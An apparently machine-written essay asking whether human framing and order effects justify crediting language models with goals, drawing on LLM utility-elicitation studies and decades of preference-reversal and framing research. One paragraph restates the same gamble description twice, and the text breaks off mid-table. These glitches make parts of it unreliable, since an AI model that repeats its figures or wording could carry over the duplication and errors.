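# Do Framing Effects in Human Choice Rescue Goal Attributions to Language Models?

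## The dismissal, the reply from human psychology, and what each must show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have started to ask whether these programs want anything. Their main method comes from economics and psychology. They have a model choose between two outcomes, repeat this with thousands of pairs, and derive a ranking from the choices. Some researchers then make a goal attribution, which is the claim that the model wants the outcomes near the top, and use it to explain and predict what the model does.

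If the two options trade places or the question is reworded, some of the model's picks change, and parts of the ranking change with them. Critics conclude that the supposed goal was an artifact of elicitation, the procedure used to get a person or a model to reveal a preference. They mean that the result came from the way of asking and not from anything the model wants. Defenders answer that human choices shift too, yet people have goals. Psychologists call the shift an order effect when a choice changes because a different option or question comes first, and a framing effect when it changes because the same options are worded differently. The research on models has split along similar lines. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes one strand that treats models as coherent entities with stable values, and another that keeps testing how stable those values are.

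### From forced choices to a ranking

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each question asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They collected twenty answers for each pair, ten with the outcomes in each order. They measured a model's preference for one outcome over the other as the share of the twenty answers in which the model chose it.

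Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers query only about 9,000, mostly pairs that look close or that involve outcomes the model has seldom compared. They then fit a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome as a quantity that wobbles from one asking to the next around a mean μ, with a variance σ² that says how much it wobbles. The predicted chance that outcome x beats outcome y is

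P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns a gap between means into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a wide gap with little noise gives nearly 100%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares. Each mean is then the outcome's fitted utility, a number whose distance from other such numbers predicts how often the model will choose one outcome over another.

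Three outcomes are enough to see how this works. Suppose a model compares $5,000, a kayak and a coffee mug, with these invented tallies:

| Pair | Wins for the first outcome as option A | Wins for the first outcome as option B | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 against kayak | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% |
| Kayak against mug | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| $5,000 against mug | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 85% |

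We can simplify the arithmetic by setting every variance to one half, which makes the denominator 1. A share of 60% then needs a gap of 0.25 between kayak and mug, and a share of 80% needs a gap of 0.84 between money and kayak. With the mug at 0, the kayak is at 0.25 and the money at 1.09, so the money should beat the mug 86% of the time. The observed share is 85%, so the fit closely predicts the result for a pair that was not used to make it.

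The same tallies also illustrate the critic's complaint. The kayak beats the mug nine times in ten when it is listed first, but loses seven times in ten when it is listed second. Changing the order reverses the bottom of the ranking, while the money stays on top either way. Averaging the two orders gives the kayak a modest lead, but the average alone doesn't show whether that lead reflects a mild liking for kayaks or is left over from a strong pull towards option A.

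Mazeika and colleagues also test their fits by forecasting unseen pairs. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model now several generations old, the fitted utilities predicted the more often chosen outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with general capability, and circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) became rare in the largest models. The researchers conclude from this that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. They add that larger models increasingly name the outcome with the highest utility when answering open questions. Their most quoted result is an exchange rate, the amount of one good that a respondent's answers imply it would give up for another. GPT-4o's answers implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

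### The dismissal and its counterexample

Written out, the dismissal of such a result has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If a respondent had a real goal concerning certain outcomes, its choices among them would not move under irrelevant changes to the question.
2. This model's choices among those outcomes do move under irrelevant changes.
3. So this model has no real goal concerning those outcomes.

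The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject one of them. Researchers often rely on something like the first premise without stating it. For example, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, chose the small open model Qwen3-4B partly because its preference between early and late rewards stayed stable under minor changes to the prompt. They treated that stability as a requirement for a preference worth studying.

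It is also open to dispute whether a given model's choices change, and whether the changes in the question that prompt this are irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded instructions and with labels other than A and B, and the resulting sets of utilities correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the whole ranking isn't noise. It is weaker evidence that close calls are stable, because a list that runs from a coffee mug to a global catastrophe will correlate well with itself even if many neighboring items trade places. It is also hard to ensure that a change is irrelevant. The researchers concede that their outcomes describe news against an unstated background, which each model may fill in differently. A rewording that changes the assumed background changes the question, and even a respondent with perfectly firm goals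 ought to answer it differently.

The reply from human psychology, the parity argument, leaves all that aside and goes for the opening premise.

1. People's choices among certain outcomes also move under irrelevant changes to the question.
2. People have real goals concerning those outcomes.
3. So a respondent can have a real goal and still make choices that move.

This is a counterexample, and one good counterexample is enough. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a possible one from a 1988 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues. Subjects considered two programs for cleaning up a polluted beach. When 104 people were asked to choose between them, 48% took the program that did more about the pollution. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they supplied the figure that would make the two programs equally good, and the experimenters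 inferred their preferences from it. Only 12% of them favored the same program. The two results should agree, since both tasks are meant to reveal which program people think is better.

The counterexample works only if the shifting choices and the goal concern the same thing. A person's firm wish to stay alive would not help if the answers that shifted were about beaches. Here, both the choices and the goal concern a cleaner beach. It is natural to say that the subjects wanted a cleaner beach and also wanted to spend less, and that the form of the answer changed how much weight they gave each wish. On this reading, they kept the goal of a cleaner beach, but the amount of money they would trade for it changed.

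Several researchers who measure models have noted similar effects in people. Mazeika and colleagues record probabilities rather than single answers because, they say, both human and model judgments vary. They call order effects a familiar problem in human experiments and also read them as a sign of indifference, which others dispute. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that the moral rankings implied by five models' choices often changed when two scenarios swapped places. They note that human moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question.

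### What the reply achieves

If the parity argument is sound, we cannot infer that a model has no goal just because its choices changed with the framing. This is useful because people often make that inference, but it is not evidence that the model has a goal. A program that prints "A" whatever the question also reverses its choice every time the options trade places. By the parity argument, that reversal cannot show that the program lacks goals, yet nobody would credit it with any, because of everything else about the program. A defender of a language model's goals therefore needs other evidence about the model. What would count as evidence depends on what having a goal requires, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. A tidy ranking would not be enough by itself. Wasson and colleagues treat an ordering of moral wrongs as necessary for weighing them but not sufficient, since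 a process with no moral content could produce one.

The reply also does not refute a more modest form of the dismissal, that shifting choices are evidence against a goal but not proof. Suppose that respondents with a goal reverse themselves on 20% of pairs when the options are swapped, and respondents without one on 60%. Respondents without a goal are then three times as likely to reverse, so a reversal is evidence against a goal. Human reversals show only that the first rate is above zero. To set the shifts aside altogether, the defender would need to show that the two rates are equal.

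If the argument is right that people and models should get the same treatment, someone who is sure of the dismissal's opening premise can conclude that people lack settled preferences too. That is hard to accept for goals in general, since it would mean that nobody wants a clean beach. It is much easier to accept for particular trade-offs. Most of the experimenters' subjects had probably never fixed a rate between pollution and public money before they were asked, and they may have worked one out on the spot from whatever the question gave them. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. Theorists who model preferences as incomplete allow for something close to this, a respondent who has no ranking for some pairs of options. A model's exchange rate between lives in different countries looks much like the subjects' rate between pollution and public money, so a defender who appeals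 to human psychology may end up supporting the critic on the very number under dispute.

### Four conclusions a critic may draw

Much of the confusion arises because critics and defenders have different conclusions in mind. The mildest is that the exchange rate is an artifact. Mazeika and colleagues obtain their exchange rates by fitting a second curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of N lives from each country. If two countries share the same slope a, the ratio between the numbers of lives with equal utility is e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their values of b. With a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1.15, the ratio is about ten to one. If new wording shrinks the gap to 0.8, the ratio falls to about five to one and the countries keep their order. Because the formula is exponential, a small shift in the answers can change the exchange rate a lot, but showing this is not evidence against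 the ranking.

Showing that the ranking is an artifact takes more evidence. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) varied the response mode, the form an answer must take, by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from the same eleven countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all eleven countries ranked equally. The researchers infer that models' answers in such tests are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". This result is damaging for the ranking, but it doesn't rule out an underlying preference. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. A person who sincerely says that all lives count equally may still lean one way when pressed,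 and the rating scales cannot show which answer better predicts what the model would do.

A single ranking can also mislead by combining several different orderings. The Thurstonian formula predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time in every pair, so it must treat any cycle in the majority choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, as error. Chawla and Thompson (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found inconsistencies that no single ordering plus noise could explain. A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better. On their account, the single ranking is partly an artifact of averaging, but not in the sense critics usually mean, because the choices behind it have plenty of structure.

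If the ranking collapses, we lose the evidence for this particular goal, say a wish to save Japanese lives ahead of American ones, but we have not yet shown that the model lacks it. To show that, a critic would have to look where the goal should be evident and find no sign of it. Those who attribute the goal to the model face an equally large gap. *Do LLMs have desires*, a research summary, says that models in paired-choice experiments consistently *report* preferring certain kinds of things, but a model can report a stable preference without wanting what it says it prefers.

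Models' unstable choices about lives in different countries could not establish that models have no goals at all, just as a person's unstable choice between a kayak and a mug does not show that the person doesn't care about $5,000. A critic who wants that conclusion would have to find the same instability nearly everywhere, or else argue from what models are, for instance that only a sentient being can want something. Framing effects, whether in people or in models, have no bearing on that second kind of argument. Khan and colleagues claim far less than that models have no goals, and they write that their results do not make evaluations of this type fundamentally invalid.

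### The narrower premise

A critic who gives up the opening premise of the dismissal can instead claim that a respondent with a real goal shifts no more than people do, and only in the ways people do, whereas models shift further or differently. Human framing effects cannot refute this claim, because it takes human behavior as the standard. Khan and colleagues lean this way when they contrast models with "humans whose values often show consistent patterns". The dispute is now about measurements. The critic must compare people and models on the same questions, and must also explain why a creature with goals could not shift more than people do. Wasson and colleagues say that whether order and wording effects are larger in models than in people "remains unsettled", and they do not try to settle it.

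The evidence is mixed on whether the models' inconsistencies are the same kind as people's. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* ran 25,920 queries on four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models often chose a safe gamble over a risky one and then put the higher price on the risky one. Psychologists found this type of preference reversal in people in the 1970s. The result favors the defender, though models learn from human writing and could reproduce a human pattern without the human cause.

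The Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied gives the critic a better case. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years, so that only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum about half the time. The researchers traced this to the position of the options and found that the size of the reward hardly mattered. Without a deadline, the same model had kept its preference when the options switched positions. So the narrower premise can hold for a model on one question and fail on another, and both the critic and the defender have to compare the model with people on the particular goal in dispute.

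## How far people's choices move with wording, order and response mode

Psychologists measure these shifts by giving each version of a question to a different group, or by giving both versions to the same people. The difference between groups shows only the minimum share of people who would have changed their answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Asking the same person twice shows directly whether that person reverses, and the best evidence of this kind comes from gambling experiments.

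### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, which is the average result over many plays. Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. One pair, with stakes in points that players could exchange for money, looked like this:

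| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 | 386 points |
| Long shot | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | 385 points |

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet in this pair all three times they offered him the choice. He also priced each bet three times, putting the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Even his lowest price for the long shot was above his price for the safer bet, so a slip of attention is unlikely to explain why his prices and choices disagreed.

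Answers like these can cost money through what economists call a money pump. Suppose an experimenter sells the student the long shot for 550 points, the last price he gave. The experimenter then lets him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buys that bet back for 400. The student now has no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter can start again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. A price is an amount of money, so someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare their chances and losses directly. Some subjects priced a bet by multiplying the win by its probability and ignoring the loss. For the pair above, that rule gives 389 points for the safer bet and 489 for the long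 shot, although the two bets have equal expected value.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between bets with imaginary stakes in six pairs and, about an hour later, named selling prices for the same bets one at a time. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put the higher price on the long shot. They rarely chose the long shot and then put the higher price on the safer bet. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they didn't, so they do not seem to have been indifferent between the bets.

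Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 volunteers finished it, playing for their own money. Seven of them were casino dealers themselves. Chips cost between 5 and 25 cents, and the unluckiest player lost $82.75. The casino results were close to those from the first laboratory experiment:

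| Setting | People | Long shot priced higher, after choosing the safer bet | Safer bet priced higher, after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, selling prices, imaginary stakes | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Laboratory, buying prices, imaginary stakes | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Laboratory, selling prices, real stakes | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, selling prices, real stakes | 44 | 81% | 10% |

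The casino game also included unfavorable bets, which players could pay the dealer to take away. In each pair, one bet carried a small chance of a large loss and the other a larger chance of a small loss. When players chose to play the first bet, 76% of the time they later offered more to avoid it than to avoid the second. A general habit of asking high prices cannot explain this, since it would have the opposite effect. The figure is less reliable than the one for favorable bets because the researchers had to drop about a third of the answers, mostly where a player had priced one bet in the pair as good and the other as bad.

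The 14 students who played for real money in the laboratory made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once. The researchers then interviewed those eleven and pressed them to change their answers. Six agreed after a little persuasion, and three more agreed after hearing how the money pump worked. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

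### Attempts to explain the reversal away

Random error was the obvious suspect. Suppose a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, reports the wrong preference with probability r when choosing, and gets the order wrong with probability s when pricing. The chance of choosing the safer bet and pricing the long shot higher is then

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

and the chance of the opposite reversal is

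pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p using the results of their three laboratory experiments. Each time, the data required p(1 − p) to be greater than 0.25, which is impossible for any probability. The error model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two expressions are equal, so both kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all answers were reversals of the first kind and 3.1% were of the second.

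The economists David Grether and Charles Plott studied preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They had expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to make the reversals disappear, or at least shrink a great deal, according to Loomes and Pogrebna in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017). The reversals persisted, and later experimenters have found them easy to reproduce and hard to eliminate.

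Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) point out that prices and choices should agree only if prices reflect preferences and the same psychological process produces both answers. The two could also disagree because the choices themselves are circular. An experimenter can check this by adding a sure sum between the two prices as an option, say 475 points for the student above. If he prefers 475 points to the long shot, his price of 550 was too high by the standard of his own choices. If he prefers the long shot to 475 points, 475 points to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot, his choices are circular.

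Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that preference reversals occur mainly because people overprice long shots. Circular choices explained perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect. People give payoffs more weight when they name a price than when they choose, which the researchers attributed to prices and payoffs both being amounts of money. They found a similar reversal in preferences about when to receive money.

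Loomes and Pogrebna tested this more thoroughly, with 184 people at the University of Warwick. Their safer bet gave an 80% chance of £12 and their long shot a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, chose between each bet and a range of sure sums four times per sum, and stated a value for each bet four times. They used the choices between bets and sure sums to work out the sum at which a person would take the bet half the time. They also tried to make the valuation task feel like a choice by avoiding any mention of prices, buying or selling, and by having people answer with a slider that always started at zero.

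| | Average value implied by choices | Average value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |

Only 13 people reversed when the values were those implied by their choices, 12 of them in the usual direction, compared with 118 when the values were stated, all but one in the usual direction. Most strikingly, 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

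People were consistent within each task. Those who stated a high value for one long shot nearly always stated a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between stated and choice-implied values for the *same* long shot was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing use very different mental processes, and they decline to say which reveals what people truly prefer. Error still plays some part in the mismatch. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer over the choices that ended in a reversal, and they attribute the pattern to imprecise preferences combined with overpricing.

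### Lives saved and lives lost

Most of the evidence on framing comes from comparing different groups of people. In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them took the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, describe such results as violations of invariance, the requirement that a rational preference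 not depend on how the options are described.

A gap of 50 percentage points means that between 50% and 94% of respondents would have reversed their choice. The share would be 50% if everyone who changed their answer moved the same way, and 94% if as many as possible moved in each direction. We cannot narrow that range without asking the same people both questions.

Later replications found a smaller effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within them. It was 1.13 in the original study and 0.60 in the replication. If the two programs are about equally popular overall, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two wordings.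 The effect size barely varied from one sample to another, which suggests that the wording sways people in general, although it swayed the students in the original experiment unusually strongly.

Other researchers have asked whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel argued that the effect came from ambiguous wording, since readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, reran the experiment with more precise wording and found that the effect survived. Other changes to the text matter more. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) showed that the effect can disappear when the risky option omits the zero outcome, such as the chance that nobody is saved. This suggests that part of the shift depends on which half of the gamble the text emphasizes. The research-methods group FORRT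 lists four replications of the 1981 paper on its page for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. All four succeeded, including one that found the effect with real diseases as well as invented ones.

Framing also changes choices about money. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game to 85 people. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at the first stage with no prize. Anyone who reached the second stage could have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose before the game began. Of the 85, 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The odds are the same as in the two-stage game, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

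### Earlier questions and starting numbers

Order effects can be smaller. Klein and colleagues updated a survey question from 1950, asking Americans whether North Korea should admit American reporters and whether the United States should admit North Korean ones. Participants were more willing to admit North Korean reporters if they had first answered the question about American ones. The effect across all samples was d = 0.30, a gap of about 15 points at most. It is debatable whether the order of the questions is irrelevant, since fairness gives someone who has just demanded access for American reporters a new reason to grant it to others.

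*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, tested whether expertise protects people from order effects. Professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of familiar moral cases presented in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, either by flipping a switch or by pushing him into its path. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups', and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a 2015 follow-up by the same researchers, neither expertise on the issue nor being made to pause and think about other ways of describing a case reduced the effects. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were swayed too. Because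 both studies compared groups, they cannot identify which philosophers would have reversed their verdicts, but they rule out inexperience as the general explanation.

A number can also influence people's answers when it has nothing to do with the question. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, say whether they would buy various goods at that price, and then name the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered considerably more for the same goods. But the digits had little effect on how students ranked the goods, and nearly all of them offered more for the better of two similar products. In other experiments, the researchers paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first offer affected how much the listeners demanded, but they still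 demanded more for listening longer.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing price effects this large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring when they asked people to value ordinary goods and gambles. Anchoring is much more reliable for factual estimates. Klein and colleagues gave people a number that was clearly too high or too low before asking them to estimate quantities such as the population of Chicago, and found effects between 1.17 and 2.42, compared with 0.60 for the disease problem on the same scale. Those effects are on guesses about facts, so they should not be used as the human standard for preferences.

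### How much of one thing for another

People's answers imply exchange rates, just as models' answers do. In Loomes and Pogrebna's averages, a long shot was worth about 0.8 of a safer bet according to people's choices, but about 2.1 according to the values they stated. The same people gave both sets of answers, so changing the response mode multiplied their exchange rate by about 2.6 and reversed which bet ranked higher.

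Prices also depend on whether a person is buying or selling. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices were a few cents below it, though the two figures come from different people and different sets of bets. Economists have since found the same gap with many other goods. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) reported selling prices several times as high as buying prices on average. The gap was widest for things people do not usually trade, such as environmental goods, and narrowest for goods that resemble money. Some of the gap is reasonable because wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can ask, though this would hardly matter for a mug or a small bet.

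Governments need a money value for preventing a death when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death for an extra $1,000 a year, they together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value is $10 million. Researchers can infer the value from wages in this way or ask people in surveys what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer pooled both kinds of study in 2006 and found that wage studies gave much higher values than surveys.

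*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explains why the methods disagree. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways besides the risk, and the people who take them have unusual preferences. Both methods also require people to weigh very small probabilities, which they do badly. To avoid this, the researchers had Americans choose between pairs of completed life stories that differed in income, age at death and other respects. The disagreement over the value of a life is only partly a framing effect, since the methods also differ in whom they study and which risks they cover. Loomes and Pogrebna's factor of 2.6 is a narrower result, but it isolates the framing effect better because the people and the bets stayed the same.

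### What stays put

People almost never choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 people a choice between these two gambles:

- a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760
- a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750

People chose between two gambles, one with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, the other with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. All of them chose the second. Another 150 people faced the same gambles split into two decisions, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these, 73% picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together make up the worse gamble, and only 3% picked the pair that makes up the better one. People still preferred more money, but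 they failed to apply that preference when they had to add up the options themselves.

Some cues have no measurable effect. Klein and colleagues tried to confirm earlier reports that a glimpse of an American flag makes Americans' political answers more conservative, and that a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire makes people more favorable to the existing social system. Both effects were close to zero in samples of thousands. A list of famous framing effects makes it look more common than it is for incidental features of a question to shift people's choices, because psychologists went looking for the features that do.

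People's answers vary mostly when they find the options about equally attractive. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning some other amount. One person never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. Between those amounts, he accepted some of the time, and more often as the prize rose. Loomes and Pogrebna found the same pattern in their own data. Their participants took the safer bet 92% of the time when the alternative was £4 for certain and 14% of the time when it was £11.

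Many moral judgments also stay the same under reframing. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argues this in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects leave moral intuitions unable to justify themselves. Demaree-Cotton answers that an intuition is unreliable in the relevant sense only if the framing is likely to determine a person's verdict, and that the existence of a framing effect does not establish this. On Demaree-Cotton's reading of the experiments, most people would have reached the same verdict under either wording.

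Later evidence is broadly consistent with this. McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.50 in the experiments that compared separate groups. Correcting for publication bias made the effect smaller but did not remove it. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points between the two wordings, so as many as 76% of people could give the same answer under both.

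But that 76% is an upper limit. It would be lower if some people moved against the trend. The effect is also an average over many different cases, so it supports Demaree-Cotton's defense of moral judgments in general better than it supports any particular judgment on a closely balanced question. In the original disease problem, no more than half the respondents can have been unaffected by the wording.

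## Why people are credited with goals despite these shifts

The parity argument assumes that people have real goals concerning the very outcomes on which their choices shift. Few of us doubt this, but anyone who defends attributing goals to a model on the same basis has to say why we attribute them to people, because the reason determines what the model must have in common with us. If the reason is that people's answers become more consistent with practice, a model's answers should do so too. Practice hardly matters if the reason is instead that goals explain people's behavior better than anything else does.

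*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes three ways people might come up with the values they report. They might report them with some error, as they would a body temperature, simply know them, as they know the multiplication table, or make them up as they answer. Slovic, who ran the casino experiment with Sarah Lichtenstein, thinks the research on preference reversals favors the third view. People who hold that view rarely conclude that humans have no goals for a model to share, though the view seems to imply it.

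### Preferences built from stable values

People construct their preferences from considerations such as how much a bet pays. Slovic describes two tests of the idea that payoffs weigh more when people price a bet than when they choose between bets, because payoffs and prices are both amounts of money. When experimenters replaced the cash prizes with things like a week's movie pass or a dinner for two, the rate of preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Another team recorded what people looked at on a screen and found that those who reversed spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them, while those who didn't reverse showed little difference. The task changed how much attention people gave each consideration, but nothing here suggests that they stopped wanting money from one moment to the next.

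According to a popular comparison in this literature, repeated by Simon et al. (2008), preferences are more like buildings an architect constructs than objects an archaeologist uncovers. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson described how people construct them, switching between several ways of choosing depending on how much effort each takes and how much accuracy matters. Someone comparing two apartments may weigh rent, size and location together. With twenty to compare, the same person may first rule out every apartment above a certain rent, including one they would have chosen after weighing everything. The method can change the choice even though the person wants the same things from an apartment throughout.

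How much people have to work out their values when asked depends on the subject. In "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views. At one end, people have a fully formed value for anything a researcher might ask about, and at the other, they hold only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. People are most likely to have fully formed values for things they know well, care about personally and have often acted on. For example, a regular coffee buyer knows what a cup is worth to her, but she has probably never worked out how much more tax she would pay for a slightly cleaner beach.

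This supports the view that people in the beach study kept their goals and changed only the rate at which they traded one for another. But a researcher could explain any shift by saying that the preference was constructed, so we need separate evidence that the basic values exist. There is plenty of it for people. Listeners charged more for a longer noise whatever first offer they heard, and nobody chose a plainly worse gamble when the two were shown side by side. Under any given wording, a model should likewise respond in the right direction when an outcome becomes better or worse. The small Qwen model failed this test on the question with a deadline, where the size of the reward hardly affected its choice.

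### Preferences that practice brings out

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had tried and failed to get rid of preference reversals, proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis" in 1996. It holds that people do have settled preferences, but respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to reflect what they want. On this account, people's choices in a one-off experiment are the least likely to reflect their preferences.

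The history Slovic recounts gives Plott some support. Raising the stakes, putting the cash on the desk in front of the subject, and letting people trade the bets in an experimental market all failed to remove the reversals. Chu and Chu in 1990, and then Cox and Grether, finally removed them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

These markets may not have uncovered a preference that was already there. Someone who loses money whenever his prices and choices disagree has good reason to bring them into line, and he can do that by changing either one. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tended to drift toward the prices people had seen in earlier rounds. Those prices depended on other people's bids, which shouldn't affect someone who is discovering his own preference. Plott's account also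 leaves out much of what people care about. People don't get repeated practice at choosing a career or deciding how to spend their last years, but we don't usually conclude that they have no goals in those decisions.

Applying the account to a language model takes care, because researchers usually ask each question in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of its earlier answers. If training counts as experience, the model in published studies is already experienced, and inexperience can't explain the shifts in its answers. If experience has to come during the conversation, researchers can supply it by showing the model its past choices and what it lost by making them. The shifts should then shrink, and conversations that began with different answers should arrive at the same preference. If each conversation instead settles on the answer it began with, the model has learned to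 be consistent but has not discovered an underlying preference.

### Taking the question as a source of information

Some shifts may not be mistakes. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out that the wording and setting of a question often carry useful information, though the usual tests of rational choice assume they don't. People are more likely to call a container "half empty" if it was full and has lost half its contents than if someone has just filled it halfway. They are also more likely to quote a new treatment's survival rate when it saves more patients than the old one did. A listener who hears "90% survive" therefore has some reason to think the treatment is good. In a 2017 experiment, such inferences were enough to produce a framing effect, and blocking them reduced it.

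McKenzie and colleagues propose a different test of consistency for cases like this. Researchers should find out how the setting changes people's beliefs and then see whether the new beliefs account for the new choices. One experiment used two applicants for a programming job:

| | Grade average | Programs written in YT, an invented language |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 3.8 | 10 |
| Applicant B | 3.1 | 70 |

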